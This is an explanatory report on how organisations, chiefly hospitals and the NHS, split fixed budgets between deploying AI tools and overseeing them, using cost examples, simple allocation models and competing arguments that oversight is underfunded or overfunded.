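# Who pays for AI oversight when budgets are fixed

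## What a fixed AI budget is and what oversight it has to cover

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to pay for both deployment and oversight. Deployment spending covers buying, building, integrating and running AI tools. Oversight work means checking those tools and how people use them, through validation, monitoring, audit, human review, documentation and incident response. In many hospitals, public agencies and companies, both come out of a fixed budget, a total that cannot rise during the budget period, so any extra money for one use has to come from another.

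Suppose a hospital has $2 million for AI this year. It has committed $1.73 million to deployment, mostly licences for separate tools that draft clinic notes, flag suspicious chest X-rays and predict which patients will develop sepsis. Another $220,000 goes on oversight, leaving $50,000. A vendor offers a scheduling tool at that price, but the head of data wants to spend the money on an analyst to recheck the sepsis model, which nobody has tested since the hospital changed its laboratory supplier. The board will not increase the budget, so the hospital must choose between the tool and the check.

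### The six kinds of oversight work

| Oversight work | What it is | Who does it | When | How the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Testing a tool on the organisation's own data and users | Data staff and future users, often with the vendor | Before launch | Once per tool, and again after a large update |
| Monitoring | Repeated measurement of performance and effects | Data, IT and quality staff, or the vendor | From launch to retirement | Recurs for as long as the tool runs |
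| Audit | Examination against set criteria by someone who does not run the tool | Internal auditors or outside firms | Once or at intervals | A lump each time |
| Human review | A person checking an output before or after someone acts on it | The staff who use the tool | At every output, or on a sample | Recurs, and rises with use |
| Documentation | Records of hazards, approvals, versions and training | Project managers, safety officers, the vendor | Mostly before launch, then at each change | Heavy at first, lighter afterwards |
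| Incident response | Reporting, investigating and repairing failures | Safety and IT staff, the vendor | After something goes wrong | Irregular, plus the upkeep of a reporting system |

Work that the table marks as done "once" may have to be repeated. In 2023 NHS England, which leads the National Health Service in England, put £21 million into AI for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 hospital trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes the preparations. Staff ran old scans through the tool, then ran it for a while in "shadow mode", where it processed scans but played no part in clinical decisions. They also documented hazards and operating procedures and submitted them to local safety and data committees. Many trusts could not or would not process forms that departed from their own templates,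 so paperwork finished at one trust had to be redone at the next.

Monitoring has no end date, because patients, data and software keep changing. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a University of Pennsylvania algorithm that predicts cancer patients' risk of death and prompts doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. A routine check showed that it had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die during the covid-19 pandemic. How often to check a tool is a matter of judgement. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is voluntary guidance published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and clinical coalition. It recommends frequent checks on tools that drive clinical decisions and periodic checks on tools that help with paperwork, but leaves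 hospitals to agree with vendors on who does the monitoring. Vendors charge for monitoring as well as for the tools, according to the trade magazine HealthLeaders.

Audits can take relatively few hours of work but many months to finish. KFF Health News reported that checking two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

Human review is the hardest of the six to price. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, reviewed 12 groups of hospital deployments and found staff still verifying and correcting AI output in several of them. At one, UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 word-level edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 patient encounters, but did not time them. A controlled study in German eye care found no significant rise in revisions, although senior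 doctors still checked the drafts. Sampling is an alternative to reading every note. In a scheme described in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a reviewer marks each factual statement in a sample of finished notes as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. The error rate is the share of unsupported statements among those marked supported or unsupported, so 12 out of 400 would give 3%. A rate above a preset limit triggers a review or a pause. Sampling measures the tool's error rate but leaves errors in unsampled notes uncorrected.

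Incident response includes switching a tool off, which also takes work. Wang and Wang cite a survey in which NHS staff reported a logistical burden after a chest X-ray tool was removed, though only 21.4% of those asked replied.

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* assigns validation and updates to the vendor, training and monitoring to the hospital, and the final decision to the clinician. In the United States, however, it is unclear who has to validate the models and who pays when things go wrong, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026).

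### Three ways a budget becomes fixed

The simplest kind of fixed budget is a cash limit that a board or legislature sets. Under NHS England's *Capital guidance 2026/27 to 2029/30*, each trust gets an allocation for routine investment, and any overspend in 2026/27 comes off its allocation for 2027/28. But trusts can trade allocations by agreement, and the better-performing ones may spend earlier surpluses.

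Budget neutrality fixes a total by law, so raising one payment within a programme requires cutting others by the same amount. Doctors' fees in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, work this way. Such a rule doesn't cap any single hospital, but a new payment for monitoring AI would have to come out of what the programme pays for something else.

The third limit is people. An organisation may have the money but nobody qualified to do the checking, or only people who already have full-time jobs. NHS England planned to have its chest tools in use from December 2023. Of the 66 trusts, 24 were using them by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. The delay was partly due to incompatible IT systems, disputes with losing bidders and a lack of staff time. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) found in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that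 where a trust had no dedicated project manager, staff did the work on top of their day jobs.

Kevin Herbert, a health economist on that evaluation, nonetheless called the implementation costs "quite modest" for a radiology department, in an interview for Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). He added that the cost records had notable gaps and that some staff had left their regular duties altogether to run the project. Wang and Wang distinguish between the work people do, the value of their time, and the cash a hospital pays out. When a salaried radiographer spends an hour checking AI output, the hospital loses an hour of scan reading but pays no extra cash, so nothing appears in its accounts. A staff shortage can therefore limit oversight even when the cash budget looks sufficient, and estimates of oversight spending based on the accounts alone will probably be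 too low.

### Capital, operating money and the pilot grant

Capital money buys things that last for years, such as buildings, scanners and servers. Operating money, which the NHS calls revenue, pays for running costs such as wages, subscriptions and electricity. NHS England sets separate limits for the two and requires digital proposals to take account of both. Approval for some schemes under £1 million depends on evidence that they add nothing to operating costs or that the added cost is affordable.

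Oversight costs are mostly wages, so they come out of the operating budget, as do the costs of many AI tools. Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*, note that vendors often sell AI as a subscription, which suits operating money better than capital. A hospital that hosts its own models needs substantial capital at the start, and then staff. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, cite a case where servers cost more than $200,000 and salaries were above $100,000 a year. They also describe a health system that gave a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but still needed a team of ten for set-up, training and support. They advise budgeting for validation, monitoring and oversight alongside the vendor's bill.

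Pilot grants make oversight hard to fund because they pay for a purchase and then stop. The £21 million for chest diagnostics averages about £318,000 a trust. When the grant ends, the trust has to pay for both the licence and the monitoring from its ordinary operating budget, where they compete with nurses, cleaning and other software. Evans and colleagues found that NHS money for AI has often been non-recurring and that the long-run cost of surveillance after purchase is poorly understood.

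NHS England required some oversight from trusts that received money from the chest fund. It released the money only after trusts had supplied baseline data, and it wanted further figures once the tools were running. Many trusts struggled to produce them. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, another of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust that it was surprising how poorly equipped many were to monitor the tools' impact, and that their ability to do so seemed to have played no part in the choice of sites. In June 2026 the UK government announced a further £20 million to take chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029 (*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*).

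A funder can protect upkeep with a ring-fence, a rule that reserves part of a budget for one purpose, but the protection is weaker if that purpose is broad. The NHS ring-fences around £1 billion a year for technology and productivity, so buying a new tool can still compete with monitoring an old one for the same money.

### Three standards for "underfunded"

Oversight is underfunded if it gets less money than some standard requires, and people who argue about whether it is underfunded often have different standards in mind.

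Under a *legal standard*, oversight is underfunded if it gets less money than the organisation needs to meet its legal duties. Such a shortfall often begins with an unfunded mandate, a duty that a legislature imposes without providing money to carry it out. The test is fairly easy to apply, but it is only as demanding as the law. For example, the Joint Commission launched a certificate for responsible AI use in 2026, but Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes it as voluntary, so a hospital can skip it without failing the legal standard.

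Under a *harm standard*, oversight is underfunded as long as another dollar spent on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm. If H(x) is the expected harm in dollars when the organisation spends x on oversight, the condition is −H′(x) > 1. Economists would favour this standard, but unlike the others, it requires numbers that hardly anybody has.

Under a *growth standard*, oversight is underfunded if spending on it grows more slowly than spending on deployment. Accounts can supply the figures, but slower growth doesn't reliably show underfunding. One dashboard may serve ten tools about as well as five, in which case oversight spending can safely grow more slowly than deployment spending. Human review may need to grow with deployment, since every extra output may need a reader.

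Return to the hospital with $50,000 left. Last year its total was $1.5 million, and this year it is $2 million.

| | Last year | This year, with the scheduling tool | This year, with the sepsis check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment spending | $1,300,000 | $1,780,000 (up 37%) | $1,730,000 (up 33%) |
| Oversight work | $200,000 | $220,000 (up 10%) | $270,000 (up 35%) |

Suppose the hospital's legal duties cost $150,000 and the sepsis check would prevent $80,000 of expected harm. If the hospital buys the scheduling tool, its oversight budget exceeds the legal standard by $70,000. The budget fails the growth standard because it grows by 10%, not the required 37%. It also fails the harm standard, because each dollar spent on the forgone sepsis check would have prevented $1.60 of expected harm.

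Even so, the hospital may be right to buy the scheduling tool. Under a fixed budget, it has to compare the check with whatever it would give up to fund it. If the tool would save $100,000, each dollar spent on it returns $2, and moving the money to oversight would leave the hospital worse off. If the tool would save $60,000, the check is the better use of the money. The hospital should move money to oversight only when −H′(x) > v, where v is the value of a dollar in the use that would lose it. Failing the harm standard is therefore a good argument for a bigger total budget, but not always for dividing the existing one differently.

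Real budgets seldom include such figures. Godoy Junior and colleagues, cited by Wang and Wang, examined 117 economic evaluations of medical AI and found that 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. Percentages of budget are easier to find. For example, the trade publication HIT Consultant (2025) reported survey medians for AI governance and safety of 2.3% in small hospitals and 6.8% in large systems. But a percentage alone doesn't show whether a budget meets any of the three standards.

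### When a check pays for itself

Oversight and deployment draw on the same budget, but spending on oversight can leave more money for deployment. If a $50,000 validation shows that a tool fails on a hospital's own patients, and the hospital then declines a $300,000 contract, it has $250,000 more for other tools than if it had bought the tool without testing it.

Something similar can happen after launch. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that introduced an information chatbot in December 2023. Few people used it and it overlapped with other systems, so managers retired it in February 2025 after a cost-benefit review. The hospital no longer needed licences, secure hosting and support for it, although nobody measured what the withdrawal cost. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in AI-assisted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a change of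 template. Staff monitoring the tool noticed, redesigned the template and retrained its users. Wang and Wang warn against expecting an effect of that size elsewhere, but without monitoring, the fault at UW Health would have continued unnoticed.

Savings help a fixed AI budget only if the money returns to it in time to be used. Cancelling a contract may not free any cash until next year, and the savings from avoiding harm may never reach the AI budget. According to Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the weakened Pennsylvania algorithm, it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. Patients and their insurers probably bore most of that loss. A hospital that pays to catch such a fault does some good but has less left to spend on AI.

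People take three main positions on how oversight fares under these conditions. The first is that it gets too little, because a new tool has a sponsor and a visible benefit, while the benefit of a good check is mostly harm that never happens. The second is that it gets enough or too much if you count the staff hours and compliance work that AI budgets leave out, and that nobody has shown how much harm much of this work prevents. The third is that the total matters less than the payment rules, because organisations tend to do the oversight that somebody will pay for.

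## The case that fixed budgets leave oversight underfunded

One argument is that whoever divides the budget bears the full cost of oversight but would bear only part of the harm it prevents. This is better than the common argument that tight budgets squeeze oversight, which is weak on its own because they also squeeze spending on the AI tools. A small model helps distinguish the two arguments.

### A model of the split

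A manager divides a fixed budget F between deployment, d, and oversight, m. More money does more good in either use, but each extra dollar does less than the one before it, and a logarithm is a simple curve with that shape. The manager chooses d and m to make this sum as large as possible:

b ln(d) + θ a ln(m), where d + m = F

Here b is the weight of the benefits from tools, a is the weight of the harm that oversight prevents, and θ (theta) is the share of that prevented harm that the budget holder bears or notices. A manager with a θ of 0.25 counts a quarter of it.

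At the best split, the last dollar is worth the same in both uses, since otherwise the manager would gain by moving it. An extra dollar is worth b/d in deployment and θa/m in oversight, so bm = θad. Replacing d with F − m and solving for m gives oversight's share of the budget:

m/F = θa / (b + θa)

With b = 80 and a = 20, the results are as follows.

| θ | Oversight's share | Out of $2 million | Out of $1 million | Harm prevented by the last oversight dollar, relative to the value of the last deployment dollar |
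|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $400,000 | $200,000 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | $222,000 | $111,000 | Twice as much |
| 0.25 | 5.9% | $118,000 | $59,000 | Four times as much |

In this model, oversight's share does not depend on the budget, F, so halving the budget halves the money for both oversight and tools. The share does fall when there is a gap between the harm prevented and the harm noticed. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.25 cuts oversight from 20% to 5.9% of the same budget. The result depends partly on the logarithm, which gives each use a constant share. With other curves, the share could rise or fall as the budget grew.

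The last column of the table gives the ratio of −H′(x) to v, which is 1/θ in the model and connects the model to the harm standard. If θ is below 1, the hospital has therefore divided its money wrongly, and a bigger total would not correct the division.

The hospital in the earlier example, which spent $220,000 of its $2 million on oversight, divided its budget roughly as if θ were 0.5. But nobody could infer θ from the share alone, because a hospital that counted all the harm, but whose oversight prevented only half as much of it (a = 10), would correctly choose the same split.

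### Why small organisations are hit harder

Most tools need some minimum of oversight before any of it does any good. Somebody has to get access to the data, learn the tool and write the test, whether 50 patients a week pass through it or 5,000. Call this minimum k for each of n tools. Only spending above nk prevents harm, so the manager now maximises b ln(d) + θa ln(m − nk). The solution is to pay the minimum and then apply the old formula to what remains:

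m = nk + (F − nk) × θa / (b + θa)

Suppose two hospitals run the same five tools, each with a minimum oversight cost of $30,000, and θ is 1 at both. The large hospital has $2 million for AI and the small one has $400,000. Oversight takes $520,000 at the large hospital, or 26% of its budget, and $200,000 at the small one, or 50%. The minimum costs reduce what the large hospital can spend on tools by 7.5% and what the small one can spend by 37.5%.

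Both hospitals pay for oversight in the model because, with a logarithm, having no useful oversight is infinitely bad. A real hospital can skip the minimum and accept the risk, and it is most tempted to do so when the minimum would take up most of its budget and θ is low. If many small hospitals do this, they will spend a smaller share of their budgets on oversight than large ones, although they need to spend a larger share. That pattern fits the survey medians HIT Consultant reported, which were lower in small hospitals than in large systems.

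*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, cites a survey in which 44% of hospitals checked predictive models for bias, mostly the larger and more profitable ones. It also reports that DEPLOYR, a hospital monitoring system, required cloud software, specialised code, access to a data warehouse with ethics approval, and registration with the supplier of the health records. Few of those costs fall much when a hospital has fewer patients.

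Some skipped checks may be defensible. A check that costs $30,000 protects fewer people in a small hospital than in a large one, so it prevents less harm and may not meet the harm standard. In that case, the hospital should also ask whether the tool is worth using without the check.

### Why organisations count only part of the harm

The main reason oversight is underfunded is that other people bear most of the cost of the errors it could prevent. *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007) estimated that share for ordinary medical injuries. It used records of patients treated in Utah and Colorado in 1992 to add up the costs of 465 injuries caused by hospital care, including lost earnings, further treatment and pain. The hospitals bore 22% of the total, through malpractice premiums and care they couldn't bill for. Patients, families, insurers and disability programmes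 bore the rest. Only 2–3% of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and about half of those who file recover anything.

With a θ of 0.22, the model allocates 5.2% of the budget to oversight. That figure is only a rough guide to AI, and it could be too high or too low. Mello and colleagues left out bad publicity, which hospitals care about. An earlier study they cite found that hospitals absorbed about two-thirds of the extra care costs for five types of injury to Medicare patients, although it counted only the costs of the original stay. On the other hand, the 22% includes malpractice premiums. Where an insurer sets premiums without much regard to each hospital's own record, preventing an injury saves a hospital none of its premium, so the θ that matters for the next decision could be lower than 0.22. The share of costs that hospitals passed on also ranged from zero to 97%, according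 to the Commonwealth Fund's *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (2008), a summary of the same research.

The gap can be even wider in a public agency. If a benefits agency's model wrongly stops a payment, the claimant loses the money and the agency spends less, at least until an appeal succeeds.

Some of the benefit also goes to vendors. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, raises the question of whether hospitals should get something back for the information their monitoring gives a private company. Two of the radiologists thought hospitals should, perhaps through a discount or paid research time.

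An organisation can also suffer harm without noticing it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed a computer scientist who had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The fault was discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues argue that such ignorance can be convenient, since the law doesn't always hold institutions liable for harms they say they never knew about. If so, a hospital has a reason beyond the analyst's salary not to fund monitoring, because it has to deal with any fault that monitoring finds.

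A manager who has to balance the budget by the end of the year also gets little credit for harm avoided in year three. UKHSA's *Investing in prevention*, a 2016 post on an official British public health blog, acknowledged that when budgets are shrinking, the case for spending that may not pay back for years "might seem impossible" to make. *Payment mechanisms to improve prevention spending in health care settings*, a 2026 evidence brief, cites research in which most of the benefits of public health spending appeared after five years and nearly all after eight. Delay probably matters less for AI oversight. Rechecking a sepsis model could protect patients the following week, though training staff or building a shared test dataset takes longer to produce benefits.

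These fractions multiply, so an organisation that bears half of the harm, notices 70% of what it bears, and sees 70% of that within the budget year has a θ of about 0.25, even though none of the three figures looks alarming by itself.

### When the boss can measure only half the job

Even a hospital that bore the full financial cost of harm could end up with too little oversight, because its board judges managers on what it can see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. A factory that pays workers by the piece may get high output but poorly maintained machines. Workers have limited attention, so under piece rates they lose pay when they give more of it to maintenance.

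In their model, leaving aside a further reduction for risk, the right reward for the measurable task depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the worker's costs of effort, and it gives the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work.

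Suppose a hospital's analysts divide their time between launching tools, which the board counts, and monitoring them, which the board can't assess. Each extra hour on launches takes 0.8 of an hour from monitoring. If an hour of launching is worth $100 to the hospital and an hour of monitoring is worth $90, each extra hour of launching loses $72 of monitoring, so a launch bonus should reflect a net gain of $28. If an hour of monitoring is worth $130, the hospital loses $4 on each extra hour of launching and should pay no launch bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured work is essential and the worker treats the two kinds of effort as interchangeable, because any bonus would draw all the effort into the measured task.

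Under this theory, an employer who understands the problem can avoid neglect by paying a flat salary and telling staff how to divide their time. Another remedy in the paper is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so a hospital could employ an analyst who only monitors. Neglect becomes likely when the board rewards launches anyway, or when one overstretched team has to do both jobs.

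### Why prevention earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why managers often don't learn from the failures that follow. Drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to telecommunications, the paper treats output as the hours people work multiplied by the "capability" of the process they use. Capability accumulates through maintenance and training, and declines through wear. A plant that skips maintenance gains production hours at once but loses capability slowly, so for a while its output rises and its costs fall.

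Machines start to fail only months after maintenance is cut, so managers tend to blame the staff and ask for more output, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. In their illustration, managers who press workers for more output get the equivalent of six extra productive hours per person each week, two from harder work and four from skipped training and improvement. The managers see only the total, so they conclude that pressure works and overestimate its effect threefold. Promotions also go to people who rescue failing projects.

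The chemicals company Du Pont had fallen into the trap by 1991. It spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran for 10–15% less of the time. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so keener managers may explain some of the difference.

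An AI team can make the same mistake. Skipping the recheck of a sepsis model frees an analyst this month, and the model may be no worse at the end of the month. Du Pont's experience also suggests that high total spending can hide the problem. A hospital may spend heavily on correcting bad outputs and investigating incidents because it spends too little on the validation and monitoring that would have prevented them.

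The model leaves out the effect of scarcity. To escape the trap, an organisation has to pay for prevention while still paying for repairs. At a BP refinery in Ohio that ran a similar programme, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months before the savings arrived. An organisation whose total budget can't rise during the year has to cut something else to cover such an increase, so it may stay in the trap even when everyone involved knows how to get out.

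### A test case: England's public health grant

Public health is a better-measured example of prevention competing with more visible spending. Central government gives English councils a grant for services such as help to stop smoking, sexual health clinics, and drug and alcohol treatment. The grant comes from the health department's budget, which also funds the NHS.

Martin, Lomas and Claxton (2020), in *Is an ounce of prevention worth a pound of cure?*, estimated what an extra pound achieves through councils' public health grants and through the NHS. Areas with poor health tend to get more money, which would distort a simple comparison. To isolate differences in spending that did not reflect local health, they used features of the funding formulas, such as how far a council's grant was from its official target. Comparing about 150 areas in 2013/14, they found that an extra quality-adjusted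 life year, meaning a year of life in full health, cost about £3,800 through the grant and £13,500 through the NHS.

A government that gave equal weight to both would move money into prevention until the two costs were equal. In the model, θ is the ratio of the costs, so the government was dividing its money as if it counted only 28% of the benefits of prevention. It then shifted spending further away from prevention. The MJ's *Charity calls for re-investment in public health grant* reported that between 2015/16 and 2020/21, NHS spending per head was due to grow by 12% in real terms while the public health grant fell by 25%. The Health Foundation's *Investing in the public health grant* (2025) put the cut at 26% by 2025/26, with poorer areas tending to lose more. If the two figures are comparable, nearly all of the cut came before Martin and colleagues published their estimate, and the government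 did not restore the money afterwards.

The estimate is uncertain. On the most cautious version, an extra £1 billion would yield about 206,000 quality-adjusted life years through the grant (95% interval 37,000 to 376,000) and 67,000 through the NHS (21,000 to 113,000). The intervals overlap, so equal value is hard to rule out. The grant also pays for some treatment, particularly for addiction. *Making the economic case for prevention*, a view from Wales, cautions that prevention doesn't necessarily save money and that economic evidence for it is less developed.

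The case is still fairly good evidence that prevention can lose out to other spending in a fixed budget even when it does more good per pound. But there are hardly any similar estimates of whether AI oversight does more good per pound than the tools it competes with for funding.

### Who makes this argument about AI

Owens and colleagues come closest to making the full argument. Almost all the 21 experts they interviewed knew that models deteriorate, yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that nobody had been monitoring anything about five years earlier, and that the first rule was to check each model once a year. A machine learning researcher thought monitoring was not a researcher's job and that hospital IT teams were too burdened with old software to do it. A legal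 expert compared relying on the doctor to catch errors with sending everyone off a football pitch except the goalkeeper.

The study calls this a "responsibility vacuum" and describes existing monitoring as informal and underfunded. It mainly blames incentives. Hospitals want to innovate quickly and fear being left behind, while the people harmed by a bad model are hard to identify. This explanation is closer to a low θ than to a simple shortage of money.

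The evidence has limits. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts and referrals, and ten of the 21 worked in clinical informatics, a field that would probably receive part of any new funding. The study contains no spending figures. One interviewee also said that health care is bad at ongoing monitoring in general, so the problem may not be specific to AI.

Conteh and colleagues make a related argument that most hospitals have a "governance capacity gap", meaning they lack the infrastructure and trained staff to supervise AI continuously. They cite a national sample in which 58.1% monitored their tools after launch in 2024, but say the studies they reviewed can't establish whether the lack of capacity causes the other failures. Wang and Wang suggest the problem may go unseen because, when a hospital books monitoring as general IT overhead, nobody can tell whether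 its staff have the capacity for the work.

### What the argument predicts

A low share of spending on oversight could reflect either a low θ or oversight that prevents little harm, so testing the argument requires better evidence than that share.

If organisations underfund oversight because other people bear much of the harm from mistakes, we would expect funding to depend on who is harmed. An organisation would spend more on checks that protect its own money, such as those for billing errors and outages, than on equally useful checks that protect patients or claimants. Government auditors would find the weakest oversight where the public bears the harm.

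Among organisations that can afford the minimum cost of checking each tool, a larger AI budget probably won't by itself raise the share spent on oversight. A fine, a payment tied to monitoring or a public scandal probably will, even if the total budget doesn't change, though the share is likely to fall again as people forget the scandal. Small organisations will probably often leave some tools unchecked rather than check all of them slightly less thoroughly.

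Validation and paperwork are likely to be relatively well funded when a launch depends on them, as are repairs after a visible failure. Routine monitoring is likely to fare worst, because no launch depends on it and its successes are invisible. Wang and Wang cite a review of 25 clinical AI frameworks, which covered planning more than later stages. That is consistent with this prediction, although frameworks don't show how money is spent.

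The most demanding prediction is that moving a dollar from tools to oversight would prevent more than a dollar's worth of lost benefits. If extra monitoring finds few faults, or if nobody acts on those it finds, then the value of a is small, and a small oversight budget may be right even in an organisation that ignores most of the harm it causes.

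## The case that oversight gets enough money, or too much

The opposite view is that organisations already spend as much on oversight as it is worth, and that some spend more. The White House, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and recommended a "try-first" culture across American industry. AdvaMed (2026), which represents medical device makers, objected to draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that recommended extra monitoring and documentation for all kinds of AI devices, and predicted "substantial burden without proportionate clinical benefit". The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents more than 1,000 for-profit hospitals and health systems, said that uncertainty about the rules can lead to "overly cautious implementation decisions that limit patient benefit". Richards (2025), writing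 for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that federal guidance requires extensive documentation and oversight from banks "even for low-risk AI tools".

The US health department (HHS) has proposed to act on this view. Developers of certified health record software must currently supply a model card, which gives detailed information about predictive tools (California Attorney General, 2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* sets out a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the model card and remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The law firm Reed Smith reports that officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. HHS estimates that all the changes together, not only the end of the model card, would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year. Those savings would not go to hospitals' AI budgets.

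Many of these bodies represent organisations that would have to pay for the oversight they object to. When the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, it received more than 100 comments. Device makers wanted to keep to existing rules, hospitals wanted manufacturers to do the work, and patients wanted more monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association, in *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), accepted that devices need checking after launch but asked the FDA not to make the checks "overly burdensome and resource-intensive". The hospitals' objection is therefore partly about who should pay.

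### A small share is not a shortfall

In the allocation model, a hospital that spends 5.9% of its AI budget on oversight may count all the harm (θ = 1) but have checks that prevent little of it (a = 5). Or it may count only a quarter of the harm (θ = 0.25) and have checks that prevent four times as much (a = 20). The formula contains θ and a only as a product, which is 5 in both cases:

m/F = 5 / (80 + 5) = 5.9%

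The split is right for a hospital that counts all the harm, but a hospital that counts only a quarter of it should be spending more than three times as much on oversight.

More figures of the same kind wouldn't help, because a share s gives only the ratio θa/b, which equals s/(1 − s). HIT Consultant reported a median share of 6.8% in large systems, so the ratio is 0.073. If b = 80, that ratio fits both a hospital that counts all of a small benefit (a = 5.8) and one that counts 29% of a large benefit (a = 20). Tracking the share over time has the same problem unless something has changed θ without changing a.

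A hospital may also have better uses for the money, as in the earlier choice between a scheduling tool and a sepsis check. The American Hospital Association reports in *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025) that nearly 40% of US hospitals have negative margins.

AI budgets also leave out checks that others carry out or that hospitals record under other headings. The association lists rules on privacy, discrimination and testing before sale that already apply to AI. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, getting even the most basic software through the FDA's usual route can cost a few hundred thousand dollars in filings, testing and compliance. The association told the FDA that vendors often pass application fees on through higher prices. A hospital may therefore be paying for some oversight that its accounts record as deployment spending.

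These points weaken the argument that oversight is underfunded because its share is small, but they don't show that the share is enough. Testing before sale can also be limited. Randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The objection also doesn't apply to the English public health figures, because Martin and colleagues estimated what an extra pound achieved in each use rather than relying on shares.

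### The harm from withholding a useful tool

While a hospital checks a tool, its patients go without it. The online essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die while a regulator delays an effective treatment. Regulators take the blame for a drug's unexpected effects but not for those deaths, so they become too cautious. The argument that prevention earns no credit is also about incentives, but it concludes that organisations are not cautious enough. A manager whose board rewards launches will tend to check too little, and a safety committee that takes the blame for accidents will tend to check too much. Whether an organisation checks too little or too much may depend on which of them controls the launch.

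This example uses invented numbers to count both kinds of error. A hospital plans to use a tool for 24 months. The tool has an 80% chance of suiting the hospital's patients and doing $50,000 of good a month, and a 20% chance of doing $100,000 of harm a month. Without a check, staff would take 12 months to notice a bad tool and withdraw it. A check costs $50,000, takes three months and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the tool is good or bad. The hospital can skip the check, wait for its result before launching, or launch at once and run the check during the first three months.

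| Expected value over 24 months | Launch without a check | Check, then launch | Launch, then check in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done if the tool suits patients | $960,000 | $756,000 | $876,000 |
| Harm done if it doesn't | −$240,000 | −$24,000 | −$78,000 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | $720,000 | $682,000 | $748,000 |

Waiting for the check prevents $216,000 of expected harm but costs $254,000: $50,000 for the check, $120,000 in delay and $84,000 from good tools the hospital rejects by mistake. Even launching without a check is better than waiting, and checking the tool while it is in use is best.

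If a bad tool would do less than about $83,000 of harm a month, the hospital should launch it without a check. Between $83,000 and about $222,000, the hospital should check the tool in use, and above that it should wait to launch. Other assumptions would move these thresholds, but the pattern supports the "risk-based" approach that AdvaMed and both hospital associations want, in which the most dangerous tools get the most scrutiny, and their objection to imposing the same duties on every tool.

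Economists have studied the same trade-off for whole technologies. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that when some harms come to light only through use, faster adoption is generally better because regulators can discover and respond to those harms sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) favours gradual adoption while society learns about the risks, and finds that firms adopt inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that a regulator either release a system immediately or put it through a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

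Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning both through use and through waiting. In their model, expansion can't be undone, and waiting delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know everything the firm knows, or how much of the harm the firm ignores. They prove that an adjustable cap on how fast the firm can expand gives the regulator the best worst-case result. A firm that privately learns of a danger can still go slower than the cap. A hospital could similarly introduce a tool in two wards and add more as the results come in.

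A hospital left to itself may still choose badly. Suppose the bad version of the tool would do $300,000 of harm a month, but the hospital counts only a quarter of it. That $75,000 is below the $83,000 threshold, so the hospital launches without a check. If it counted all the harm, it would wait, and the expected result would be $394,000 better.

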